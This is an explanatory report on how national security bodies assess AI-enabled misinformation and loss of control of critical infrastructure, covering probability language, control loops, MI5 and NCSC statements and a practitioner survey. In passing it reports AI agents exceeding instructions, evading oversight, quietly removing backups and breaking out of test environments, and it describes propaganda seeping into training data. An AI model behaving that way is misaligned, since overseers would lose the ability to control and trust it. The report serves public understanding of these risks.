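# AI-Enabled Misinformation and Loss of Control of Critical Infrastructure as National Security Concerns

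## Background: security advice, infrastructure and advanced AI

National security bodies (the agencies, councils and commissions that assess threats to the state) associate advanced artificial intelligence with two dangers, AI-enabled misinformation and loss of control of critical infrastructure. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, transport, finance, health and communications. These bodies worry that AI will spread persuasive falsehoods on a large scale, and that operators will lose the ability to monitor or control the physical processes they run, either because attackers use AI against them or because AI that the operators installed themselves goes wrong. Officials use both "misinformation" and "loss of control" in several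 senses, and the evidence differs considerably between those senses.

The UK government's 2023 assessment *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* warned that synthetic media could erode public trust in government, and that AI built into infrastructure without proper controls could create new kinds of failure and new openings for attack. How much weight such warnings deserve depends on who issues them, what words like "likely" mean in them, and how the equipment works.

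### Who advises governments on security

Intelligence assessment offices analyse information that others have gathered and tell leaders what it means. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation does this for the prime minister and the National Security Council, using secret intelligence, news reports, academic work and advice from outside experts. Its drafts usually go to the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior officials from across government review and endorse them.

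Domestic security services, such as MI5 in Britain and the FBI in the United States, investigate spies, terrorists and saboteurs. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of MI5, advises the owners of important sites on guarding their buildings and vetting their staff.

Cyber agencies defend computer networks. Britain's is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The Cabinet Office calls the NCSC the country's technical authority on cyber security. The American counterpart is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), CISA coordinates national efforts to protect infrastructure but depends heavily on private owners' willingness to take part.

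Governments also appoint temporary commissions. Congress chartered the Gilmore Commission in 1999 to study terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction, and the US defence department chartered the Hart-Rudman Commission in 1998 to look at the security problems of the coming century. Such a commission can recommend new laws and agencies, which an assessment office normally avoids. It also disbands once it has reported, so nobody has the job of correcting its judgements later.

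### Assessments, forecasts, policies and warnings

A threat assessment is a judgement about who might do harm, by what means, how probable it is and how bad the result would be. The Joint Intelligence Organisation compares the work to a jigsaw with missing pieces: analysis fits together the pieces that exist, and assessment describes the whole picture anyway. Because so much is missing, the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell analysts to separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official who sets standards for the UK's analysts.)

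A forecast is narrower than an assessment. It states what will happen by some date, so anyone can check it afterwards. An assessment may contain forecasts, but much of it explains the present or the past, and some official risk documents avoid forecasting. The *National Risk Register*, Britain's public list of the most serious risks it faces, describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office stated in the 2023 edition that these scenarios are not predictions. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers slow-moving problems such as disinformation and the effects of AI, carries a similar disclaimer. It would therefore be unfair to count a worst case that never happened as a failed prediction, although the disclaimers also make these documents very hard to prove wrong.

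Policymakers can decide what to do without waiting for an assessment. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave state and local governments a larger role in protecting infrastructure. The order also called for a national risk register by December 2025. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service had been unable to find a public copy of the register.

Warnings to the public or to industry are meant to prompt action. In April 2026, for example, CISA, the Environmental Protection Agency and others warned American waterworks that groups affiliated with Iran were targeting equipment commonly used at their plants. Warnings tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. In a June 2026 lecture at RUSI, a defence and security institute in London, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that his agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting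 critical infrastructure and its supporting suppliers in the year to May, and that it believed about 75% had links to states. RUSI published its account under the title *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which omits that the figure was the agency's belief and covered only incidents it had managed.

### The language of likelihood

Intelligence analysts seldom have the data to calculate a probability, so they use words, which readers interpret differently. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent argued for tying these words to odds. In one of his examples, circumstantial evidence makes it about 90% likely that a site is a military airfield, so the briefer says it is "almost certainly" one.

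A British analyst today would have to choose a different phrase for 90%. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's defence ministry, developed a common scale in the early 2000s, and analysts across government now use an updated form of it, the probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these seven bands:

| Term | Approximate probability |
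|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Some of these terms cover higher odds than they suggest in ordinary speech. A chance of about 17%, the same as rolling a six with one die, counts as "highly unlikely". When British officials judged in 2023 that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, they meant there was a 25% to 35% chance that it would.

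Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability of the event. The rating depends on how good the information is, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. Two analysts might both call an attack "likely", one based on many independent reports and the other on a single source. The second judgement deserves a lower confidence rating, and new information could easily overturn it.

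Not every official document uses the yardstick. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a chance of 5% to 25% counts as "high" likelihood, because the register compares rare disasters with one another. An event with a 15% chance is therefore "high" in the register but "highly unlikely" in an intelligence assessment. For the register, the government assesses the likelihood of malicious acts over two years, because attackers change their plans quickly, and of all other risks over five.

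### What counts as critical infrastructure, and who owns it

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure in US law as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The British test, in NPSA's *Critical National Infrastructure*, is whether loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The British definition includes the essential workers who run the equipment and excludes the parts of a sector that the country could do without for a while.

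The US and UK governments both group critical infrastructure by sector. The United States has 16 sectors, including energy, water, dams, food and financial services, and the UK added data centres to its list in 2024. Deciding which facilities matter has proved harder than naming sectors. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A separate priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Officials have since focused more on maintaining functions such as electricity supply, so that the loss of any one site matters less.

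Sectors also depend on one another. The British guide to the 2026 register describes a national power cut as setting off a "domino effect" through water, communications and transport, and takes account of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

There is no clear basis for American officials' long-repeated claim that private companies own 85% of the country's critical infrastructure. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, traced the figure to a 2002 strategy document that cites no source. He also reported a study by three George Washington University students he had advised, which showed that the private share depends heavily on what is counted. In Florida, private owners hold 77% of the utilities the students counted, but the publicly owned 23% serve 92% of the population. Private ownership is still widespread, so governments often have to persuade or regulate the people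 who run these systems rather than simply give them orders.

### A water tank as a control loop

Most infrastructure runs on control loops, such as the one that keeps the water in a town's tank at a chosen depth. Suppose the operators choose four metres. A sensor in the tank measures the depth and sends the figure to a controller, a small industrial computer, which compares it with the chosen depth, called the set point. When the water drops to three and a half metres, the controller sends a command to an actuator, in this case a motor that opens the inlet valve. When the sensor's reading returns to four metres, the controller closes the valve.

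An operator follows all this on a screen, called the human-machine interface, which may be many miles from the tank. The operator can use it to change the set point, or to override the controller and work the valve directly. In its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses the term "manual mode" for a system that people control completely.

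The loop depends on accurate readings. If a broken or tampered sensor reports three metres when the tank is full, the controller will hold the valve open and the tank will overflow, while the operator sees a tank that still needs filling. For dangerous processes, engineers add a separate safety system, such as a float switch near the tank's rim that shuts off the inflow whatever the controller commands. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the control system so that one fault could not disable both, but NIST notes that some modern products combine them.

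Water utilities can fall back on manual operation. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, describes how a Pennsylvania utility stopped pumping at one station and ran it by hand after an Iran-affiliated group hacked it in November 2023. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up computers and demand payment, made waterworks in California, New Jersey and Nevada run manually for a time. Stored water gives operators time to switch to manual operation. Other processes give them much less, because some control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds, too fast for any human operator to keep up with.

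### Why these systems stand apart from office networks

Operational technology is the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical processes, as distinct from the information technology used in offices. An office can install a security update overnight and restart its machines, but a water treatment plant may have to plan the same interruption weeks ahead and test the update first, because an unexpected stop could spoil the water or damage equipment. According to NIST, office equipment usually lasts three to five years and operational technology 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Many older controllers lack encryption, password protection or the computing power to add them.

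The main reason to separate a plant's control network from the corporate network is that some controllers cannot protect themselves and must rely on the network around them. NIST recommends firewalls between the two, a buffer network so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other, and separate passwords for each. Some plants use one-way gateways, which can let readings out to the office without letting commands back in. With these barriers in place, a malicious email attachment may disable the billing system without putting the valves at risk.

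This separation has weakened because remote access spares staff long drives between scattered pumping stations and managers want live data from the plant. Hinchman told Congress that these connections have made it easier for online attackers to reach critical equipment. The American water sector has close to 170,000 systems, and many of the smaller ones cannot easily afford to replace old equipment or hire security staff.

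### AI models and agents

Developers train an AI model on vast amounts of text, images and other data until it can produce new text, computer code, pictures or speech on request. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools. It issues a command, a computer runs it, and the model chooses the next step based on the result, with little or no human direction. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work alone or in large teams. They can also search software for security flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. The leading public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers offer the best models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind the leading ones. Agents still make mistakes and sometimes exceed their instructions, and developers' methods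 for monitoring them are imperfect. Assessments from 2023 or 2024 describe much weaker systems, so official judgements need to be read with their dates in mind.

### Hazards, threats and vulnerabilities

Security writers distinguish the source of a harm from the weakness that exposes people or systems to it. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, which explains disaster planners' terms, defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Security bodies generally use the word more narrowly. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* distinguishes accidents and natural hazards from threats, which come from people who mean harm. The 2023 British assessment of generative AI likewise defines a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent". A vulnerability is a feature that makes a person, place or system more susceptible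 to hazards or threats.

At the water tank, a storm that floods the pump house is a hazard, a hacker who wants the tank to overflow is a threat, and a controller that still has its factory password is a vulnerability, even if no hacker ever finds it. AI can fall into any of these categories. A hacker who directs an AI agent at the controller is a better-equipped threat. An AI system that the utility installed to manage its pumps may add a vulnerability if outsiders can manipulate it. If an agent opens the valve through its own error and nobody intended harm, the event is a hazard, although an operator watching the screen might not be able to tell it from an attack.

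## What national security bodies say about the two dangers

Some officials who warn about AI worry about foreign governments that use it to deceive voters or break into power grids, while others worry about AI systems that escape human control. The British government's 2023 assessment placed both dangers in one framework, but later texts mostly treat them separately. The latest public assessment by the American intelligence agencies does not connect AI with disinformation (falsehoods spread to deceive).

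### American assessments from 2021 to 2026

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021. Its members, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, expected hostile states to use AI for faster cyberattacks and for influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change what a population believes or does. They thought the government was unprepared and asked it to create a task force and an operations centre to counter foreign disinformation.

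In their 2024 annual threat assessment, the intelligence agencies reported that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence campaigns and that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). In their 2025 assessment, they judged that China's military probably planned to use language models to write fake news and imitate people online.

In the 2026 edition of the *Annual Threat Assessment*, by contrast, U.S. intelligence agencies gave AI its own section (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They noted there that generative AI can produce realistic video and audio, but did not mention that anyone might use it to deceive. Most of the section concerns competition with China, which aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

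The same section contains the agencies' only statement about losing control of AI. They called it essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use AI, and they wanted engineers to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before the armed forces and intelligence services deploy autonomous systems widely. They did not describe how control might fail, how likely that was or when it might happen, so the statement reads more as a principle for policymakers than as a threat assessment.

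The agencies were far more specific about infrastructure. They named China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American critical infrastructure, and also listed Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs. They reported that China and Russia continue to work on pre-positioning, which means gaining lasting access to a network in order to disrupt it later. They also estimated that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport.

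The agencies do not mention AI in their discussion of cyber threats. In their section on AI, they say only that it could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. They therefore describe a serious danger to infrastructure without claiming, as British officials do, that AI makes it worse.

The agencies listed disinformation among Russia's "gray zone" tools, meaning hostile acts short of open war, along with sabotage and the manipulation of energy markets. They also described terrorist groups turning to online propaganda after military setbacks. They did not link either activity to AI.

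This restraint can reasonably be defended. In the foreword, the agencies cautioned against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat to the United States, and they limited the document to the most serious threats, mainly over the coming year. They also offer policymakers more in classified briefings, so an omission from the public version does not prove that they see no danger. An agency that doubts that AI-made falsehoods have much effect could leave them out in good faith.

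The short time frame cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the agencies included quantum computers able to break today's encryption, which no country has yet built, and a count of Russia's icebreakers. Deepfakes already exist, and the agencies had written about them two years earlier. They gave no reason in the public text for dropping the subject. By then the administration had closed several offices that tracked foreign disinformation, so the omission could reflect policy as easily as a new judgement of the evidence.

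### MI5's speeches of 2025 and 2026

McCallum (2025) covered both dangers in a few minutes near the end of *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, his annual speech as head of MI5. He said states already exploit AI "to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks", and that would-be terrorists try to use it for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets. He gave no example of an election that AI had affected. Earlier in the speech, he called attempts by Russia-based figures to stir up violence and division online in Britain "largely unsuccessful".

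He also said that MI5 needed to examine future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He stressed that he was not forecasting film plots, and he gave no date or probability for the risk. In his view, AI might never "mean" anyone harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. This was an unusual subject for MI5, which normally deals with human enemies who intend harm.

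In his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, launched that year inside MI5's headquarters. As a permanent team, it can correct its judgements as the technology changes. According to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, the centre's analysts draw on every kind of source to "separate the bluster from the realities". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported that the centre works with the National Crime Agency and the NCSC.

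McCallum also referred to the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want, and argued that humans have never faced an actor able to out-think them. This lack of precedent is a good reason to study the danger, but it is little help in estimating how probable the danger is, and it leaves MI5 with no past cases against which to test its judgement.

He gave more weight to biological weapons than to any other way people might misuse AI, but stressed that this threat had not yet materialised. He was more definite about computer networks, where he said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders. The word doesn't indicate how large the effect is, and both sides might gain. He made a narrower claim about terrorists, saying that MI5 had caught some of them trying to use AI to improve their scouting and methods of attack.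 He did not say that AI had made any of them succeed.

In another part of the speech, McCallum asked the public to help make the country more resilient. To explain why everyone should take national security seriously, he cited hackers' attacks on energy and water systems, including in the United States, and a destructive cyberattack on an energy generator in Britain. He did not attribute the attacks to AI.

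The head of MI5 was almost dismissive of the people behind misinformation. He said that AI can produce propaganda and radicalising material tailored to an individual, and that authoritarian governments invest heavily in trying to distort and divide British society. But he added that "their trolls aren't geniuses" and gain a foothold only if the public lets them, according to Gibraltar Chronicle's *MI5 chief says 'true whole-of-society effort' needed to counter terror threats*. NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists* reports that when a journalist asked about Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum, he called Russia's online trolling comparatively unimpressive.

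These remarks are consistent if propagandists have so far put a great deal of effort into mediocre work. They don't establish whether AI would make that work more effective. AI could help considerably if the propagandists failed because they wrote poor English and misread their audience, but better writing may change little if they failed because few people saw their posts or cared about them. McCallum's point about footholds also implies that officials and journalists can help trolls by exaggerating their importance.

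### A British forecast with a date

The NCSC has been more precise than MI5. According to RUSI's summary, the agency's chief executive also presented a forecast in his June 2026 lecture that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in older technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. If "likely" follows the probability yardstick here, it means a 55% to 75% chance.

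The forecast concerns known vulnerabilities, which would be enough for an attacker using AI because so many plants still run old controllers. An attacker with AI agents could look for the same flaw at hundreds of sites, while a human team might have time for only a few. The NCSC did not define "at scale", so people may still disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast came true.

### The EU, NATO and China

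European institutions have continued to treat manipulated information as a security problem in its own right. The EU's diplomatic service publishes regular reports on "foreign information manipulation and interference", its term for deliberate, coordinated manipulation by foreign actors. NATO adopted an approach to "information threats" in 2024, and its members agreed that hostile states and other groups use such methods to confuse and divide allied societies. Both institutions describe a current problem in which foreign adversaries harm democratic politics and social cohesion, with AI as one tool among several.

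China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, lists both AI-generated falsehoods and the loss of human control over AI among the risks that developers and users should manage. It is written for industry and regulators and does not estimate who is likely to cause these risks. The Chinese government also censors political speech, so it treats as harmful much information that European governments would protect. Chinese and European documents can therefore use similar wording even when officials want to suppress very different things.

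### What American practitioners think

Officials speak carefully in public and governments clear what their agencies publish, but a confidential survey can show whether practitioners hold the same views in private. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American specialists more than 70 questions on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included retired generals, diplomats and former White House staff.

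The researchers asked practitioners to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72%. Automated disinformation and the manipulation of narratives came second at 51%, although the intelligence agencies had left this danger out of their AI section a few weeks before the survey began. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI tied at 39%.

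#### Information warfare

Much of the concern about disinformation was about its effect on leaders and analysts. When the researchers asked how much hostile information operations that use AI threaten decision-making by national leaders, 51% of respondents rated the threat high or critical, including 17% who rated it critical. Only 8% rated it low, and 10% were unsure. These answers don't measure how many respondents expected AI to swing an election.

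Three scenarios came out close together as the most serious:

- AI systems that generate and adapt influence campaigns by themselves, faster than anyone can counter them (60% of respondents chose this one).
- Fake intelligence reports, made with AI, that influence policy during a crisis (55%).
- A loss of confidence among intelligence agencies in intercepted signals and satellite images.

In the last two, deception could do harm without persuading any voters. An analyst may believe a fake image and give a president bad advice, or may reject a real image after seeing too many fakes.

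Tkeshelashvili and colleagues noted that in July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool in Google Earth that let anyone generate fabricated satellite images. Within a day, fake pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, were circulating. The episode shows how easily people can now fake evidence that used to require a satellite. The researchers did not report that any government believed the pictures.

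Tkeshelashvili and colleagues relied more heavily on an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab into the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material. Investigators found that a public web archive widely used to train AI models held 37 pieces of English-language content from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. They also got a large, freely available model to reproduce a false Russian article about biological laboratories almost word for word. These findings show that propaganda can get into a model's training data, but not that an AI system has run a campaign or misled an analyst. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore went too far in calling them direct evidence for the mechanism behind all the respondents' concerns.

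Respondents also saw large benefits in AI. Many expected it to help intelligence analysts sort through more material than they can read and spot connections they would miss, provided that people checked the results. Eighty-seven percent agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public sources, which helps both intelligence agencies and their opponents.

#### The chance of losing control

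The survey's best-known result is respondents' median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with many near one end or the other, so the median is a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed.

The answers may vary partly because people interpret the question differently. "Outside human control" could describe one AI agent that ignores its limits for an afternoon, or a system that no government can ever shut down. Two people who agree about the future could reasonably answer 90% and 5% if one had the first meaning in mind and the other had the second.

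Answers to another question fit this explanation. Only 26% of respondents saw a 10% or higher chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, although this question covered a period more than twice as long. Most people who saw a substantial chance of AI operating outside human control apparently thought mass death was much less likely.

In written comments, some respondents feared a slower loss of control, in which staff would lose skills and organisations would forget which tasks they had handed to AI or which backups it had quietly removed. This could happen in a control room without an AI dramatically escaping. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Many complained that the government had no procedure for acting on such signs.

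The survey closed just before companies began to report that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and acted on real systems in the summer of 2026. Respondents might well answer differently now.

#### Cybersecurity and infrastructure

Only 42 people, most of them cybersecurity experts, answered the optional questions on infrastructure. Each answer therefore moves a result by more than two percentage points, so small differences between options mean little.

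Within that group, 88% expected AI to significantly improve or even transform cyber defence, yet 57% thought it would favour attackers in the near term. These views can both be right because, even if defenders soon have excellent tools for finding and repairing flaws, thousands of separate utilities have to install them, and an attacker needs only one that has not. When asked which three challenges would dominate, 70% included attacks that outpace defenders, 68% included easier entry for unskilled attackers, and 57% included the number of attacks.

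They worried most about AI that finds software flaws and turns them into weapons, which 52% rated a critical risk and 90% rated critical or high. Almost all (92%) believed that AI agents could already find such flaws on their own. In the written answers, however, several argued that AI would mostly help attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, and that the most likely victims were poorly funded operators of water systems, rural power and town services. This agrees with the NCSC's forecast and suggests that ordinary precautions, such as changing default passwords and separating networks, would still prevent a lot of harm.

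The researchers also asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, answered that it depends entirely on how the system is built. That answer is probably the most useful of the four for engineers, because it means that designers can provide for control or neglect it.

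Almost all of the group (93%) wanted some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks, but they disagreed about its form: 36% preferred federal minimum rules with additions for each sector, 31% preferred separate standards for each sector, and 26% preferred mandatory federal rules for all.

#### How far to trust the survey

The researchers found respondents through their own professional networks and through referrals from those respondents. They acknowledged that this method probably attracted people who already thought AI risk was important. All the respondents were based in the United States. Respondents also all saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top of a list.

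The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, campaigns for stricter control of AI and hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safely. The Institute for Security and Technology states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the published report includes many answers that do not help the campaign, including complaints that talk of superintelligence is hype. Even so, this kind of recruitment could inflate the figures on loss of control more easily than the others. The ranking of disinformation is somewhat more reliable, because people who worry about AI in general have no obvious reason to place disinformation above the other options.

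### Agreement on infrastructure, division over misinformation

The table compares the sources that name a harm, an actor and a period most clearly.

| Source | AI and misinformation | Infrastructure and control of AI | Who causes the harm | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | No link made | Cyberattacks on infrastructure; humans must keep control of AI | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, criminals | Mainly the next year |
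| McCallum, October 2025 | States use AI to manipulate elections | AI sharpens cyberattacks; autonomous AI may evade oversight | States, terrorists, AI itself | Misuse now; autonomous AI in the years ahead |
| MI5 speech of October 2026, from LBC | AI tailors propaganda to individuals | AI intensifies the cyber contest; AI may out-think people | States, terrorists, AI itself | Misuse now; no date for the rest |
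| NCSC forecast, from RUSI | Not covered | AI exploits known flaws in old equipment | Attackers in general | By 2028 |
| Survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Second-ranked threat | Attacks outpace defenders; AI operates outside human control | Adversaries, AI itself | Up to ten years |

British and American officials agree that foreign states and criminals are already attacking infrastructure. British officials expect AI to make such attacks more common, but American agencies have said little about this in public.

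They also agree that people should stay in control of AI, but they disagree when keeping control would slow its adoption. In January 2026 the Pentagon stated in its AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Two months later the intelligence agencies asked for careful engineering before wide deployment. Among the practitioners in the survey, 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

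The United States and Europe have diverged on misinformation. In 2021 an American commission called for a new government centre to fight foreign disinformation, and in 2025 the US intelligence agencies were still reporting Chinese plans to produce it with AI. By 2026 the agencies no longer mentioned the subject when discussing AI, while the EU and NATO still treated it as a threat to their members. The survey suggests that this change came more from the top of the American government than from its security professionals, about half of whom still ranked automated disinformation among the three greatest threats from AI.

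## What "misinformation" covers and who may act against it

American and European officials disagree about misinformation partly because they define it differently, and the definition affects whose speech a government monitors. Some officials focus on whether a statement is false, others on whether someone meant harm by it, and the EU focuses mainly on how the people who spread it behave.

### The terms and what each leaves out

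In its broad sense, misinformation includes honest mistakes as well as lies. In *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) used the word only for falsehoods spread without meaning harm. They called falsehoods shared to cause harm "disinformation", and genuine information shared for the same purpose "malinformation". A more common test for disinformation is the intent to deceive. Under that test, a website owner who invents political news to earn advertising money is spreading disinformation, even if he means no harm.

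Propaganda promotes the cause of a government or movement. It can be true, and its source can be obvious, as with a state broadcaster. An influence operation may also rely on true material, but its organisers usually hide their part in it.

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), prefers the term FIMI, which *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) defines as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could threaten values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. States, other groups or their proxies may be responsible. Falsehood is only one of the methods the EEAS lists, along with fake accounts, forged letters, online harassment and the censorship of critics. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research group, pointed out that this shifts attention from content to behaviour.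 A foreign agency that uses thousands of fake accounts to promote an accurate news story is engaged in FIMI.

"Cognitive warfare" is the loosest of these terms. Officials use it for efforts to gain an advantage over an opponent by shaping how people perceive things and make decisions. The target may be a single negotiator or terrorist, whereas an influence operation targets a population.

| Term | Must the information be false? | Must someone intend a result? | What it includes that most of the others leave out |
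|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (broad sense) | Yes | No | Honest mistakes |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes, to deceive | One person's deliberate lie, with no organisation behind it |
| Malinformation | No, it is genuine | Yes, to harm | Private or secret facts exposed to do damage |
| Propaganda | No | Yes, to promote a cause | Open persuasion from a declared source |
| Influence operation | No | Yes, to change a population's beliefs or actions | Organised covert campaigns, foreign or domestic |
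| FIMI | No | Yes, to manipulate | Foreign harassment and silencing of critics |
| Cognitive warfare | No | Yes, to gain an advantage | Steering one opponent's decisions |

### Attempt, reach, belief and event

Official statements often fail to distinguish four things that need different evidence. An attempt is what the propagandist does, such as posting a fake video. Its reach is the number of people who see it. Its effect on belief is the difference between what those people now think and what they would have thought otherwise. Its effect on events is a change in what happens, such as an election result or a riot. Investigators can establish an attempt from account records or intercepted messages, but they need a comparison group to measure an effect on belief. Effects on events are harder to prove, because investigators can't observe how the same election would have gone without the video.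 When the head of MI5 said in 2025 that states use AI "to manipulate elections", he could have meant any of the four.

During the 2024 American election, a fake video appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a Russian state-sponsored operation produced the video, which went viral before officials and politicians from both parties debunked it. This shows that the operation tried to deceive people and reached some of them, but not that anyone lost faith in the count or stayed home on election day.

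President Trump blurred the distinction in a televised address in July 2026, when he released intelligence documents that he said showed Chinese interference in American elections. He said China had acquired 220 million voter files. CNN's *Key moments from Trump's speech claiming declassified documents show US election vulnerabilities* (2026) found that the documents described espionage and included some analysis of what China could do with the data, but no case of China exploiting it. The documents therefore do not show even an attempt to influence voters. Khaleej Times' *'Shocking vulnerabilities': Trump accuses China of 2020 election interference* (2026) notes that American intelligence agencies reported in 2021 that they had no indication that any foreign actor had altered, or tried to alter, registrations, ballots or results.

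People who doubt the danger can make the opposite mistake. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called the claim that Russian meddling caused Trump's 2016 victory a hoax. He may well be right that the meddling didn't decide the result, but Russia could still have made a serious attempt to influence it.

### Five hard cases

Suppose foreign spies steal a politician's real emails and publish them before an election. Nothing in the emails is false, so they are malinformation rather than disinformation. The European External Action Service (EEAS) treats the hack as a crime, and it treats a manipulative campaign to publicise the emails as foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). But the emails may tell voters something they have good reason to know, and an official who suppresses them to thwart the spies also keeps the truth from the public. It makes more sense to act against the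 hackers and their fake accounts than against the documents.

If a chatbot gives the wrong voting date by mistake, the error is misinformation. None of the other terms covers it, because nobody lied or ran a campaign. The error could still keep people from voting. Officials can correct it without much risk to free speech, since the date is public record. If somebody had planted the wrong date in the chatbot's training data, the same answer would be the product of disinformation, and the voter could not tell the difference.

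The maker of a satirical deepfake shows something that never happened but expects viewers to get the joke, so they don't intend to deceive anyone. If someone else crops out the caption and reposts the video to fool people, it becomes disinformation. The footage is the same in both cases, so neither software nor an official can classify the video without knowing who posted it, for whom and why.

When a citizen sincerely repeats a foreign agency's falsehood, the agency is spreading disinformation and the citizen is spreading misinformation. The citizen's post isn't foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), because it is neither manipulative nor coordinated. A paper from EUISS, the EU's foreign policy research institute, argues for extending the analysis to activity that may not be explicitly intentional or coordinated, because foreign campaigns often succeed by exploiting existing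 stories and trends. Researchers need to follow a story through the ordinary people who pass it on, but a government agency that does the same begins to monitor its own citizens for their opinions.

In March 2026 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American embassies a cable on countering foreign propaganda. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'* (Satter, 2026) reported that he encouraged diplomats to work with the Pentagon's psychological operations units. Lawfare, a national security publication, reported that embassies were to recruit local influencers to carry American-funded messages that would feel local in origin. If an embassy hides its role, this is an influence operation, even if every message is true. The host government could reasonably call it foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), since it would be foreign, coordinated,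 intentional and disguised. The EU's definition of FIMI also requires a threat to values or political processes. American officials could answer that they pose no such threat, and whether people accept that will depend on which government they trust.

### Why falsehood might be a security matter

The argument for involving security agencies has five premises:

1. Hostile states and groups try to mislead the population.
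2. Their falsehoods reach many people, or a few who matter.
3. Some of those people change what they believe or do.
4. The change damages something the state has a duty to protect, such as a fair election or public safety.
5. The government can reduce the damage without doing greater harm itself.

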